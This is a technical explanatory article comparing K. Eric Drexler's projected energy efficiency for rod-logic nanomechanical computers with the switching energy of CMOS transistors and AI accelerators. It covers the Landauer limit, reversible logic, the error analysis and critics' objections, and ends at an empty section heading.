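# Nanomechanical computer projections compared with the efficiency semiconductors have reached

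## Nanomechanical computers, semiconductor chips and how to compare them

A nanomechanical computer is a proposed computer that would work by moving solid parts a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick. It would represent a 0 or a 1 by the position of a part, such as a rod pushed forward or left in place, whereas an electronic chip uses a voltage. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the best-known design in the 1980s and early 1990s, and calculated that it could do the same computing as the transistors of the day for roughly a billionth of the energy. Nobody has built a nanomechanical computer. Conventional chips have since become more efficient by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the advantage Drexler calculated is now much smaller.

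Computing with moving parts is far older than electronics. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, cites the abacus, Charles Babbage's brass-geared Difference Engine, designed in 1821, and a calculator that Thomas Fowler made from sliding wooden rods in the 1840s. By 1999 researchers had made only single components at the molecular scale. In 1996 a team at IBM Zurich used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to push ball-shaped carbon molecules along steps in a copper surface, like beads on a wire. In the same year researchers made a mechanical latch about 50 nm in size and operated it with a similar instrument. Manufacture is still the obstacle. Seet (2022), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Design and Simulation of Reversible Molecular Mechanical Logic Gates and Circuits*, notes that chemists cannot yet make molecular mechanical logic gates efficiently.

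Drexler called the design rod logic. Rods about 1 nm wide, each carrying knobs, slide lengthwise inside a solid housing. Where two rods cross at right angles, the position of the first determines whether one of its knobs blocks a knob on the second. When the clock mechanism pulls on the second rod, it slides only if it is not blocked. Such a crossing, called an interlock, is the rod-logic counterpart of a transistor. Interlocks can form a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and a designer can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone.

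### From a 1981 proposal to a worked design

The first projection, *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), said little about computers. It argued that chemists who learned to design proteins could use them to build machinery with every atom in a chosen place. Three paragraphs dealt with computing, and they mentioned machinery modelled on Babbage's only as a "crude approach". Drexler thought it highly likely that a cube 0.1 micrometres on a side, containing some 10⁸ atoms, could hold a bit or perform a logic operation and also pass signals to its neighbours. At that size, a cubic centimetre would hold at least 10¹⁵ active elements. Drexler gave no figure there for the energy per operation.

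*Engines of Creation* (1986) presented the wider vision to general readers, with mixed results for the research. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler complained that popular fantasies about self-replicating "nanobots" had made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. That may be one reason why so few experiments exist to compare with the calculations. The technical case was made separately, in a 1988 conference paper that presented rod logic and examined whether thermal noise would disrupt it. Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), supervised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, came next, followed by the textbook *Nanosystems* (1992). The textbook's chapter on computers ranges from single gates and registers (the cells that hold a processor's working data) to clocking, power supply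 and cooling.

The finished design would be a processor 400 nm on a side that draws 60 billionths of a watt and carries out about a billion instructions a second, or roughly 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. Freitas lists its parts as a million interlocks, 100,000 rods, 10,000 registers and a flywheel to even out the flow of energy. Dividing the volume by the number of interlocks gives 64 cubic nanometres for each, which is four orders of magnitude denser than the 1981 estimate.

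Freitas estimates that a typical desktop computer in 1998 performed about 10⁸ operations a second. If its processor drew 20 watts, a plausible figure for the time, it performed five million operations per joule, and the projected efficiency of rod logic was about two billion times higher.

The case for rod logic rests on energy and size, not speed. A mechanical part has to move whole atomic nuclei, which are thousands of times heavier than electrons, and a push travels along a rod no faster than the speed of sound in the rod. Freitas estimated that mechanical switches might take at least about 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to switch, and that electronic devices could be a thousand to ten thousand times faster.

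### What a chip does with its energy

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, a technology that pairs two complementary types of transistor so that a circuit draws little current except while it is changing state. Seet compares changing state to charging and discharging a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. The energy needed is proportional to the size of the transistor and to the square of the voltage. Ordinary CMOS does not recover this energy, so all of it becomes heat. The amount lost when one logic element changes state is called the switching energy.

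Users care about larger units of work than a single switching event. An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the multiplications and additions that make up most of the work of a neural network. Engineers count these in FLOPs (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. The energy a FLOP takes depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits (the format FP16) can form 65,536 patterns, eight bits (FP8) 256, and four bits (FP4) only 16. A circuit that multiplies shorter numbers needs far fewer transistors, so an accelerator that supports several formats usually does more operations for the same energy in the shorter ones, but the arithmetic is coarser. An efficiency figure is therefore of little use without the precision it applies to.

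Chips can be compared with Drexler's processor by their operations per joule, which is numerically the same as operations per second per watt, since a watt is one joule per second. A chip that draws 700 W and does 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 700,000 attojoules (an attojoule, aJ, is 10⁻¹⁸ joule). At 60 nanowatts and a billion instructions a second, Drexler's processor uses 60 aJ per instruction. At face value, the chip is about 10,000 times less efficient than Drexler's processor, whereas the desktop computer of 1998 was billions of times less efficient.

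### Heat, erasure and the Landauer limit

Temperature also sets an energy scale for these figures. The atoms in any warm object jostle at random, and the typical energy of that motion is kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 zeptojoules (zJ). A zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joule, or a thousandth of an attojoule; Drexler wrote this unit as "maJ", for milli-attojoule. If a barrier of only a few kT separates a device's 0 from its 1, random motion will soon push the device over the barrier and lose the bit.

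kT also fixes the least heat that erasing a bit can release. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this minimum in 1961. Before erasure a random bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and afterwards it is certainly 0. Information theory measures such uncertainty as entropy:

H = −p(0) ln p(0) − p(1) ln p(1)

Here p(0) and p(1) are the probabilities of the two states. The formula gives ln 2, about 0.69, for the random bit and zero for the erased one. Total entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, or about 2.9 zJ at room temperature. This is the Landauer limit, and Seet cites experiments that have demonstrated the principle.

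Freitas describes a simplified version of Drexler's register, in which a ball sits on one side of a barrier to represent 0 and on the other to represent 1. To erase the bit, the mechanism lowers the barrier, and the ball drifts at random over both sides. A spring-loaded rod then pushes the ball to the 0 side. The ball's random impacts resist the rod much as a gas resists a piston, and the work of pushing, about kT ln 2, becomes heat.

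The Landauer limit applies only to computing that discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Logic like this, whose inputs can't always be recovered from its output, is irreversible, and the limit applies to it. A circuit that passes its inputs along with the result keeps the information, and no law of physics sets a minimum heat for it. But keeping the information is not enough to avoid wasting energy. Seet gives the example of an ordinary CMOS inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Its input can always be recovered from its output, yet it wastes all its switching energy because the circuit doesn't recover the charge. Reversible logic in the full sense must both preserve the information and recover most of the signal energy.

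Rod logic is partly of this kind. Freitas gives its loss as about 0.013 zJ per gate per cycle, some 200 times below the Landauer limit. The gates can go below the limit because their rods slide back the way they came and erase nothing; erasure happens in the registers. A whole instruction involves many gates and registers and dissipates 60 aJ, about 20,000 times the limit. One operation on the 700 W chip dissipates about 240 million times the limit.

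### A design calculation beside a product

The chip's operations per joule come from a product that people can buy, run and measure, whereas Drexler's 10¹⁶ comes from adding up calculated losses in a machine that no factory can make. The chip's 700 W covers memory, the interconnect that carries data, error handling and any compromises needed to make working chips at a saleable price. Drexler's figure does include a drive system and power supply, which many paper designs leave out. But 10,000 registers at one bit each, as Freitas assumes, hold little more than a kilobyte, while an AI accelerator works with tens of gigabytes or more. *Nanosystems* discusses random-access memory and links to the outside world in a survey of further devices.

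The units don't match either. Drexler's processor executes instructions, the elementary commands of a general-purpose machine, while the accelerator performs FLOPs. Freitas treats a billion operations a second as about a gigaflop (a billion FLOPs a second). This overstates rod logic's performance if the simple processor needs several instructions for one floating-point multiplication. But the comparison may also put rod logic at a disadvantage, because a general-purpose processor does extra work to fetch and decode every instruction, while an accelerator spreads that work over thousands of multiplications. Without a design for a rod-logic accelerator, any conversion between instructions and FLOPs is a guess that could be off by a factor of ten or so.

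Drexler uses the term exploratory engineering for calculating the performance of devices that nobody can make. The standard example is the rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reprints a passage in which Drexler says that engineers in the early twentieth century understood the physics of rocket propulsion well but lacked the means to build large vehicles. They could still work out what such a vehicle would be able to do. The aim, in words that Nanotechnology Now quotes, is to describe "lower bounds to the performance achievable" with devices that physics allows. Pessimistic assumptions are preferred because, if every estimate is cautious, a real machine should do at least as well as the calculation. This aim may also explain the choice of rods over molecular electronics. Freitas lists being easier to understand and model among the advantages of mechanical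 computers, and calculating a lower bound requires a device that its designer can analyse, even if a better one exists.

The method does not predict when anything will be built. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson judged that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but objected that showing what physical law permits gives almost no indication of how soon anyone will achieve it.

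Other critics doubt the performance itself. The physicist Richard Jones found no obvious errors and no violations of physical law in the book. But in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, Jones objected that many vital components remained "black boxes" and that Drexler's supporters underestimated the strong surface forces and constant Brownian motion at the nanoscale. Jones expected these problems to be worst for devices meant to work in ordinary surroundings rather than in a very cold, near-perfect vacuum.

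Seet gives an example of an estimate that leaves out an energy loss. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and colleagues had proposed a later mechanical design, made of rigid rods and rotary joints, and treated drag in the joints as the main source of heat. Using their figures, Seet calculated that at 100 million cycles a second the parts would have kinetic energy several orders of magnitude greater than kT. The parts start and stop in every cycle, so the machine must either recover that energy or lose it as heat. Springs can't recover all of it. Even the cantilevers of atomic force microscopes, in ultra-high vacuum, lose between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of their energy in each radian of oscillation (about a sixth of a full cycle), and Seet expects logic parts to do worse. Seet was developing a rival, lighter kind of gate and so had a reason to look for this flaw. The objection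 also doesn't automatically apply to rod logic, because *Nanosystems* does analyse the dynamics and energy losses of its moving rods.

Still, the case shows a weakness in any claimed lower bound. Estimating each loss in a model cautiously doesn't protect against a loss the model omits, and such omissions nearly always mean that the real machine performs worse than calculated. Reviewers at the US National Research Council reached a similar view in 2006 after examining the error rates, speeds and thermodynamic efficiency in *Nanosystems*. They wrote, as quoted by Drexler, that such properties "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and they asked for experiments. Until someone measures the heat from a working rod-logic gate, the 10¹⁶ figure is best read as a level of performance that no known law forbids, with an uncertainty that nobody can yet estimate.

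## How the rod-logic energy and speed figures were calculated

Drexler's figure of 10¹⁶ instructions per joule is based on an estimate of the energy that one sliding rod loses each time it moves. He made the estimate in chapter 11 of his 1991 thesis, which became chapter 12 of *Nanosystems* a year later. The calculation starts with the rod, then moves to gates and registers, and then to a whole processor with its drive system. Most of the steps are simple enough to check by hand, and one published figure may be off by a factor of ten.

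### From an interlock to a NAND gate

Suppose a rod in its resting position represents 0 and a rod pulled forward represents 1. At each interlock, the input rod's knob blocks the output rod while the input is 0 and moves out of the way when the input becomes 1.

When the output rod crosses two input rods, the clock's pull slides it only if both input knobs are out of the way, which means that both inputs are 1. The rod's movement therefore represents the AND of the inputs. To get NAND without extra parts, the designer shifts the knob that the output rod presents to the next stage, so that a rod that has moved counts as 0 and one that has stayed put counts as 1.

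The input rods must settle before the clock pulls the output rod. Once later stages have used the result, the output rod must return before the input rods do. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), a review of low-energy computing, describes the drive as a smooth ramp from one position to the other, a pause, and a ramp back. A spring connects the clock to each rod. If something blocks the rod, the spring stretches, then returns most of the stored energy when the drive moves back.

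Drexler's worked example is a rod 1 nm wide and 66 nm long that switches in 0.1 nanoseconds. It has 16 inputs and 16 outputs, meaning that 16 earlier rods can block it and it can block 16 later ones. This leaves about 2 nm of rod length for each knob.

Crossed rods of this kind can form a programmable logic array, a grid that computes any chosen set of logical functions. Freitas notes that such an array needs three successive rod displacements, although a different linkage can compute a simple AND, OR or NOT in one. At 0.1 ns each, three displacements and three returns take 0.6 ns, which leaves some time for the registers within the 1 ns period of a 1 GHz clock.

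### What one rod loses

If the rod travels about 1 nm in 0.1 ns, its average speed is 10 metres a second. Sound travels through diamond at about 10,000 metres a second, according to Freitas, and would cross the 66 nm rod in about 7 picoseconds, a small fraction of the 0.1 ns the rod takes to move. The rod therefore moves almost as a single rigid piece, which keeps energy losses down.

Drexler counted three main kinds of loss:

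- **Vibration.** Starting and stopping the rod sets off waves along its length and in the housing, and their energy ends up as heat. A smooth drive excites much weaker waves than a sudden jerk.
- **Sliding drag.** The atoms of the rod and the channel are already vibrating with heat. As one surface slides past the other, it scatters these vibrations and loses a little momentum to them. The drag force is proportional to speed, so halving the speed halves the energy lost over a given distance.
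- **Heating by compression.** A knob rattles slightly in whatever space it has. When the drive presses it against another knob, that space shrinks and the knob warms, as a gas does under a piston. A slow mechanism would get this energy back on the return stroke, but a fast one loses part of it.

Together they total about 2 zJ per complete rod cycle, roughly half of kT. The review identifies friction in the sleeve bearings as the dominant loss in Drexler's concept, and later mechanical designs eliminated those bearings.

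A solid diamond rod of these dimensions would have a mass of about 2.3 × 10⁻²² kg. If its speed rises and falls smoothly, it peaks at about 16 metres a second, when the rod's kinetic energy is about 28 zJ, or 7 kT. To lose only 2 zJ over a cycle, the drive has to recover all but about 7% of that peak energy.

A 7% loss over a full oscillation (2π radians) is about 1% per radian. The atomic force microscope cantilevers that Seet cites lose between 0.01% and 0.1% per radian, so Drexler's assumption is less demanding than it may sound, since it allows the rod to lose ten to a hundred times as much. But a cantilever is one solid piece vibrating in a vacuum at a much lower frequency, and it has no knobs to slide past. Friction between sliding surfaces would be a better test. Nested carbon nanotubes are among the smoothest sliding surfaces known, yet their measured friction seems to exceed Drexler's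 numbers by orders of magnitude. The tubes' edges may cause the extra friction, and edges are hard to model from first principles.

If the rod lost all its kinetic energy at the end of each stroke, the two strokes of a cycle would dissipate about 56 zJ, nearly 30 times Drexler's estimate. Strong friction could increase the loss further, because the drive would have to do work against it throughout the stroke. Energy stored in the drive springs could also add to the total.

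### Why registers cost more than gates

A rod serving many gates loses 0.5 kT, less than the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT for erasing one bit. This is possible because the rod slides back while its inputs are still in place, so it erases no information.

Freitas describes the general scheme, a retractile cascade. The machine keeps all the inputs and intermediate results until the computation is finished. It then copies the final answer into a register and runs the steps backwards until every rod is back where it started. The forces that hold a rod in position may store many kT of energy, but the drive recovers most of it. The losses shrink further as the rods move more slowly, and Drexler found no loss mechanism in the gates that would keep their losses from approaching zero.

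A register has to erase its old bit before it can store a new one, and in Drexler's design it does so without using any other copy of that bit. Once the barrier is down, the spring-loaded rod must do at least kT ln 2 of work to push the stored ball back to the 0 side, however slowly the rod moves.

Writing the next bit need not dissipate a comparable amount of energy. To store a 1, an input rod pushes the ball against the spring before the barrier rises. Freitas points out that the machine can recover this work when the spring rod retracts. Erasure unavoidably dissipates 2.9 zJ, more than the 2 zJ that a whole logic rod loses in a cycle.

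How much this matters depends on how often a computer erases bits. Freitas estimates that a conventional architecture erases 0.1 to 1 bits per gate per cycle, and a retractile computer perhaps fewer than 0.0001. Drexler's processor has one register for every hundred interlocks, so it would erase at most about 0.01, which is much less than an ordinary computer but still well above the lowest rate that reversible logic might achieve.

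### From the rod to the processor

The complete processor, with its million interlocks, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers, runs at 1 GHz and executes about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), or one instruction per clock cycle. The 60 nW that Freitas reports comes from the book; in the thesis Drexler put the power at about 100 nW. Dividing the instruction rate by the thesis's power gives the efficiency:

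10⁹ instructions per second ÷ 10⁻⁷ watts = 10¹⁶ instructions per joule

The 60 nW version comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶, which Freitas rounds to 10¹⁶.

A million interlocks cycling a billion times a second make 10¹⁵ interlock cycles a second. Dividing the same total power, 60 to 100 nW, by that rate gives an average of 0.06 to 0.1 zJ per interlock cycle, including the registers and drive.

| Quantity | 1991 thesis | 1992 book |
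|---|---|---|
| Processor power | 100 nW | 60 nW |
| Energy per instruction | 100 aJ | 60 aJ |
| Instructions per joule | 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| System energy per interlock per cycle | 0.1 zJ | 0.06 zJ |
| Stated loss per gate per cycle | 0.013 zJ, alongside 0.031 kT | 0.013 zJ |

The thesis's two figures for the loss in the last row differ by a factor of ten, since 0.031 kT is 0.13 zJ at room temperature. Freitas's two figures, 0.013 zJ in one section and about 0.003 kT in another, agree with each other.

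Freitas's figure of 0.013 zJ appears to be a decimal-point error for 0.13 zJ. A single rod loses 2 zJ, and dividing that among its 16 interlocks gives 0.125 zJ, or 0.030 kT, each. A gate would then lose about a twentieth of the Landauer limit, rather than the two-hundredth that follows from Freitas's figure.

The power budget favours the smaller value. If every register erased a bit in every cycle at the minimum energy, the registers would use 29 nW. A million gates losing 0.013 zJ each would add 13 nW, for a total of 42 nW, which leaves 18 nW of the 60 nW total for the drive. At 0.13 zJ each, the gates alone would use 130 nW, more than either published total. The larger value is still possible, though, because many rods would be shorter than the example, since the processor has only ten interlocks per rod, and some rods would stay blocked in any cycle. If the rods lost a third as much as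 the example on average, they would use about 67 nW, and adding the registers would bring the processor to roughly the thesis's 100 nW.

Either value for the gates could be right, so the system total is the safer basis for comparison with chips. It also includes more of what a working computer needs. The uncertainty about the gates has less effect on this total, because erasure in the registers could account for 30% to 50% of the power whichever value is correct. Drexler's forecast of a 100 W desktop machine also depends on the efficiency of a complete system.

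### The comparison with transistors in 1991

Drexler claimed that rods would use less energy than transistors, not that they would switch faster. His example rod took 100 picoseconds to switch, while the fastest experimental transistors of the time took about 10. He calculated that the rod would use less than a millionth of the energy of those transistors, and less than a billionth of the energy of the CMOS then in use.

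These ratios also imply rough switching energies for the transistors Drexler had in mind. At 0.1 zJ per interlock, an advantage of a billion implies about 100,000 aJ for the CMOS then in use, and an advantage of a million implies about 100 aJ for the experimental devices. If Drexler took 0.013 zJ as the loss per gate, both values would be nearly ten times lower. So even in 1991 the choice of transistor changed the ratio by a factor of a thousand, and the famous factor of a billion comes from the comparison with the less efficient CMOS then in use.

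Even with its tenfold disadvantage in switching time, the proposed 1 GHz processor would have been far faster than the commercial processors of 1991, which ran at tens of megahertz. Its small size also made up for slow signals. A push travelling at the speed of sound in diamond would cross the 400 nm processor in about 40 picoseconds, well within one clock cycle. Crossing a chip 2 cm wide would take 2 microseconds, or 2,000 cycles, so a large machine whose parts had to exchange data constantly by mechanical means would lose this advantage.

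Merkle (1989), in a newsgroup post titled *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules*, estimated that rod logic would dissipate about 1 zJ per interlock operation, with a switching time of 50 picoseconds. The 1991 processor averages a tenth of that energy or less. Its rods take twice as long to switch, but that alone would only roughly halve the losses from drag, so most of the improvement must have come from changes in the design or in how Drexler calculated the losses. The estimate should have wide error bars because it changed tenfold in two years and neither version was based on an experiment.

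Merkle was comparing rod logic with the parametric quantron, a reversible superconducting electronic device proposed by the physicist K. K. Likharev. The quantron would lose only 0.001 zJ per operation, a thousandth of what the rods would lose, but it would run at 4 kelvin and take a nanosecond per operation. Merkle reckoned that the difference in energy loss would largely disappear if the rods ran colder and slower. That seems right, because making each stroke last 20 times as long and lowering the temperature 75-fold would together cut the loss more than a thousandfold, if losses fall in proportion to both changes.

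The low energy use therefore did not depend on mechanical parts. Much of the saving came from reversible operation. Merkle remarked that there was no particular reason to think either proposal was optimal. The CMOS in Drexler's comparison dissipated its signal energy every time it switched, so the factor of a billion reflects both a change of technology and a change to reversible logic.

### Whether thermal and quantum noise would spoil the result

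A computer built this way with 10¹⁵ interlock cycles a second would go through about 3 × 10²² cycles a year. To average one error a year, it would need a failure probability of no more than about 3 × 10⁻²³ per interlock cycle.

Drexler's error calculation concerns the thermal vibration of the rods. Heat makes a rod stretch and shrink at random, and if the far end strays too far, its knob may fail to block the next rod. For an elastic rod held at one end, the typical displacement σ depends only on temperature and stiffness:

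σ = √(kT / k_s)

Here k_s is the rod's stiffness, the force needed per unit of stretch. A solid diamond rod 66 nm long and 1 nm square has a stiffness of about 16 newtons per metre, which gives a σ of 0.016 nm. A real rod with knobs would be somewhat less stiff, so 0.02 nm is a reasonable round figure for σ. An error in this design requires a displacement of about 0.7 nm, or 35 times σ.

These random displacements follow a normal distribution, so large deviations are very rare. A tolerance of 10σ would keep errors to about one a year. At 35σ, errors would almost never happen, and the rod could be about one-twelfth as stiff as assumed and still average only about one error a year. The design would have a comfortable margin if vibration were the only source of error.

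Critics reply that this covers only the rod's stretching and leaves out the random motion of the whole rod. They are right that this motion is large. Heat alone would make a free rod with the mass estimated above drift at about 4 metres a second, while the drive moves it at an average of 10 metres a second. In the 0.1 ns of one stroke, the rod would drift about 0.4 nm, which is not far below the error threshold.

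However, the next stage reads the rod's position only at the end of the stroke, when the drive spring holds an alignment knob against a stop. Interatomic repulsion makes that contact very stiff, so the formula for σ applies to the rod's position again. Random motion in mid-stroke may make a rod arrive slightly early or late, which the clock has to allow for, but it doesn't by itself put the wrong bit into the next gate.

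Even if Drexler underestimated friction a thousandfold, that would not raise the error rate for a rod held in place. Whatever drains energy from a moving part also gives it random kicks, and by the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, greater drag means stronger kicks. But the extra drag also damps the motion those kicks cause, and the formula for σ, the spread of a resting rod's position, contains no friction term. More friction would still make the processor hotter and slow the rods.

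Quantum effects look minor when calculated directly. The rod's slowest stretching vibration has a frequency of roughly 60 GHz, and one quantum of energy at that frequency is about 1% of kT. Thermal motion is therefore much larger than quantum motion, and the quantum correction to the rod's position is negligible.

The critics also use quantum mechanics to question the losses. Under the uncertainty principle, any mechanism that holds a rod in a precise position and responds quickly must also exert a minimum random force on it. One estimate puts the thermal force noise implied by Drexler's drag figure at only a few times this minimum. The critics argue that real machinery at room temperature should be far noisier than the quantum minimum, especially when it consists of separate parts that slide and collide, so the drag figure must be too low, perhaps by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

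This is an argument from plausibility. No physical law prevents a device from working near its quantum limit, and the estimate depends on the precision and response time assumed for the drive. *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022) lends some support to the general idea, since its simulated molecular gates worked close to reversibly under thermal noise. However, it did not test Drexler's rods at 1 GHz, and the friction seen in nanotubes favors the critics. On the evidence so far, the error rate seems to be one of the better-supported figures in the design, and the 2 zJ loss one of the weaker ones.

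Thicker rods are stiffer and slower rods lose less energy to drag, so a designer could probably fix a noisy design by adding mass or reducing speed. It is much less certain that the result would still beat transistors. If the critics are right about the losses and the clock stays at 1 GHz, the processor would manage roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ instructions per joule instead of 10¹⁶. That would still have been far more efficient than any computer of 1991, but it would be roughly 7 to 70 times as efficient as a 700 W chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, before allowing for the difference between an instruction and a FLOP.

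## How far the energy of a transistor switch has fallen

The energy figure for transistors in Drexler's comparison has changed far more since 1991 than the figure for rods. The billionfold advantage he gave rods implied that a CMOS transistor of the day used about 100,000 aJ per switch. A single transistor in the newest chips uses 30 to 50 aJ, so transistors have closed roughly three and a half of the nine orders of magnitude. That estimate can shift by about one order of magnitude either way, depending on the starting figure and on which parts of the device it includes. Most of the gain came before 2001, while chip makers could still lower the voltage.

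### Why a switch costs CV²

A CMOS gate signals to the next gates by charging or discharging their input terminals and the connecting wire, which together act as a capacitor with capacitance C. When the output goes from 0 to 1, a transistor connects it to the supply at voltage V, and a charge CV flows in. The supply delivers all of this charge at voltage V, so it provides an energy of CV². The capacitor stores only half of that energy, because its voltage rises from 0 to V in proportion to its charge, averaging V/2. The other half turns into heat in the transistor.

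When the output returns to 0, a second transistor connects it to ground and the stored half becomes heat too. As *Freely scalable and reconfigurable optical hardware for deep learning* (2020) explains in a supplementary note, the supply provides energy only on the upward step. The total for one full cycle, up and down, is:

E = CV²

Some authors quote ½CV² for a single step, so published figures can differ by a factor of two for that reason alone.

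The formula includes neither the transistor's resistance nor the clock speed. A transistor that conducts better charges the output faster but wastes the same half of the energy. A chip running at half the frequency draws half the switching power, but each switch uses as much energy as before. Drexler's rods, by contrast, lose less energy to drag when they move more slowly.

Engineers have no standard measure of operations per volt, but halving the voltage cuts the switching energy fourfold, because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. A capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farad) uses 1,000 aJ per cycle at 1 V and 250 aJ at 0.5 V. Rod logic has no equivalent term, because its drive recovers most of the energy it supplies.

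According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the change to CMOS cut the power for a given computation more than thirtyfold. Earlier circuits drew power even while holding a steady value, and a gate is switching only about 1% of the time. Most processor designers had adopted CMOS by the mid-1980s, so Drexler's baseline already included that gain.

### Shrinking the transistor and its voltage together

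In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if a designer shrinks every dimension of a transistor and lowers its voltages by the same factor, the electric fields inside stay the same and the device keeps working in the same way. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. In a typical step between generations, a factor of 1.4, capacitance falls 1.4-fold and the square of the voltage twofold, so the energy per switch falls about 2.7-fold. *The Future of Microprocessors*, an article based mainly on Intel's chips, puts the saving at 65% per two-year generation.

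The gates also become 1.4 times faster, and twice as many fit in the same area. Together, the three effects leave the power per square millimetre almost unchanged, so under Dennard scaling each generation could do nearly three times the work without running hotter.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the industry kept supply voltages at 5 V so that chips would work with the rest of the system, even as transistors shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Switching in 1991 therefore used more energy than transistors of that size required, and some of the later progress came from making the delayed cuts in voltage. By 2001 the supply had fallen to 1.2 V, according to ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures and Emerging Research Devices* (2001), part of the chip industry's joint forecast. The drop from 5 V to 1.2 V cuts the energy 17-fold even if the capacitance stays the same.

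### How leakage stopped the voltage

A transistor switches by raising and lowering an energy barrier in the path of the current. Its threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which it starts to conduct properly. Electrons in a warm chip vary in energy, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier when the transistor is off. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold change in current. *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* (van Gerven, 2024) calls this limit fundamental to CMOS efficiency. Transistors in working chips need closer to 100 millivolts.

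Thresholds were once about 800 millivolts, and leakage was too small to matter. Leakage grows tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold drops, so lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts multiplies leakage by 100,000. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of switching power in 1-micrometre chips to about 10% in 100 nm chips. By the 90 nm generation, in the mid-2000s, leakage was affecting the power of whole chips, and designers almost stopped lowering the threshold.

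The supply voltage then had to level off as well. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, so lowering only the supply makes the chip slower. Raising both voltages restores the speed and reduces leakage but uses more energy per switch. According to the National Research Council's report, the best compromise is reached when leakage power is about 30% of switching power. Refrigeration would reduce leakage, but for small and medium-sized systems its cost usually outweighs the gain.

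Once supply voltages settled near 0.7 V, shrinking transistor dimensions by a factor of 1.4 reduced capacitance but not voltage, so each generation cut the switching energy only 1.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Running the smaller gates faster would have overheated the chip, so clock speeds leveled off and manufacturers added processor cores.

In 2001, industry planners expected a supply of 0.4 V and a switching energy of 2 aJ by 2016. A minimum-width transistor of the 14 nm generation, which reached production around 2014, uses 32 aJ according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), the value the planners had forecast for 2007. Of this sixteenfold difference from the 2016 forecast, higher voltage accounts for about a factor of three and capacitance for the rest. The planners had assumed a gate 9 nm long, but *Limits of CMOS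 and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) points out that even the "2 nm" process IBM announced in 2021 has a 12 nm gate. Names such as "2 nm" no longer refer to the length of any part.

Leakage uses less of a chip's energy than some forecasters feared. A 2014 study cited by Ho and colleagues found that it was under 2% of a processor's energy. Ho and colleagues also multiply a typical leakage of 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor by 0.65 V and by the 80 billion transistors of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, which gives 520 W, most of the chip's 700 W rating. Real chips must leak much less than that, partly because designers reserve fast, leaky transistors for the circuits that limit the clock speed and use slower ones with higher threshold voltages elsewhere. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC offers six threshold levels spanning 200 millivolts in its 2 nm process,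 according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting-edge 2nm process node*. Leakage should vary a hundredfold or more across that range.

### What fins and wrapped gates changed

In a flat transistor the gate lies on top of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. As the channel gets shorter, the voltage at its far end pulls electrons through the part farthest from the gate, and the transistor no longer turns off fully. In the 2010s manufacturers turned the channel into a thin fin with the gate on three sides. The newest design, called gate-all-around, splits the channel into a stack of horizontal sheets and surrounds each with the gate. TSMC had used fins since its 16 nm generation and replaced them with sheets at 2 nm, as the journalist Dave Lammers reported from an industry conference in December 2024.

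Better gate control lets the chip run at a lower voltage with the same leakage and speed. TSMC's engineers told the conference that the sheets had their clearest advantage over fins at 0.5 to 0.6 V. Further refinements gave 20% more speed and 75% lower standby power at 0.5 V, according to the trade site SemiWiki. Going from 0.7 V to 0.5 V would halve the energy per switch, a useful gain but far from a return to Dennard scaling. Fins and sheets bring a transistor closer to the limit of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, but they can't take it below that.

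Gates that wrap around the channel also add capacitance, because they sit close to the metal contacts on either side. The stray capacitance between gate and contacts stores charge that does nothing to control the current. In IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), the successor to the earlier industry forecast, this stray capacitance was already larger than the capacitance over the channel. Making fins taller or adding sheets increases the current, but past a certain height it no longer improves the trade-off between energy and speed.

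In the 2020 forecast, the energy per switch falls by only about 11% per generation on average until 2034, against an industry target of more than 30%. TSMC seems to have done better at 2 nm, since Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, reports that power fell 30% from the 3 nm generation. That is still less than half the percentage reduction that Dennard scaling used to provide.

### Switching energies from 1990 to the 2 nm generation

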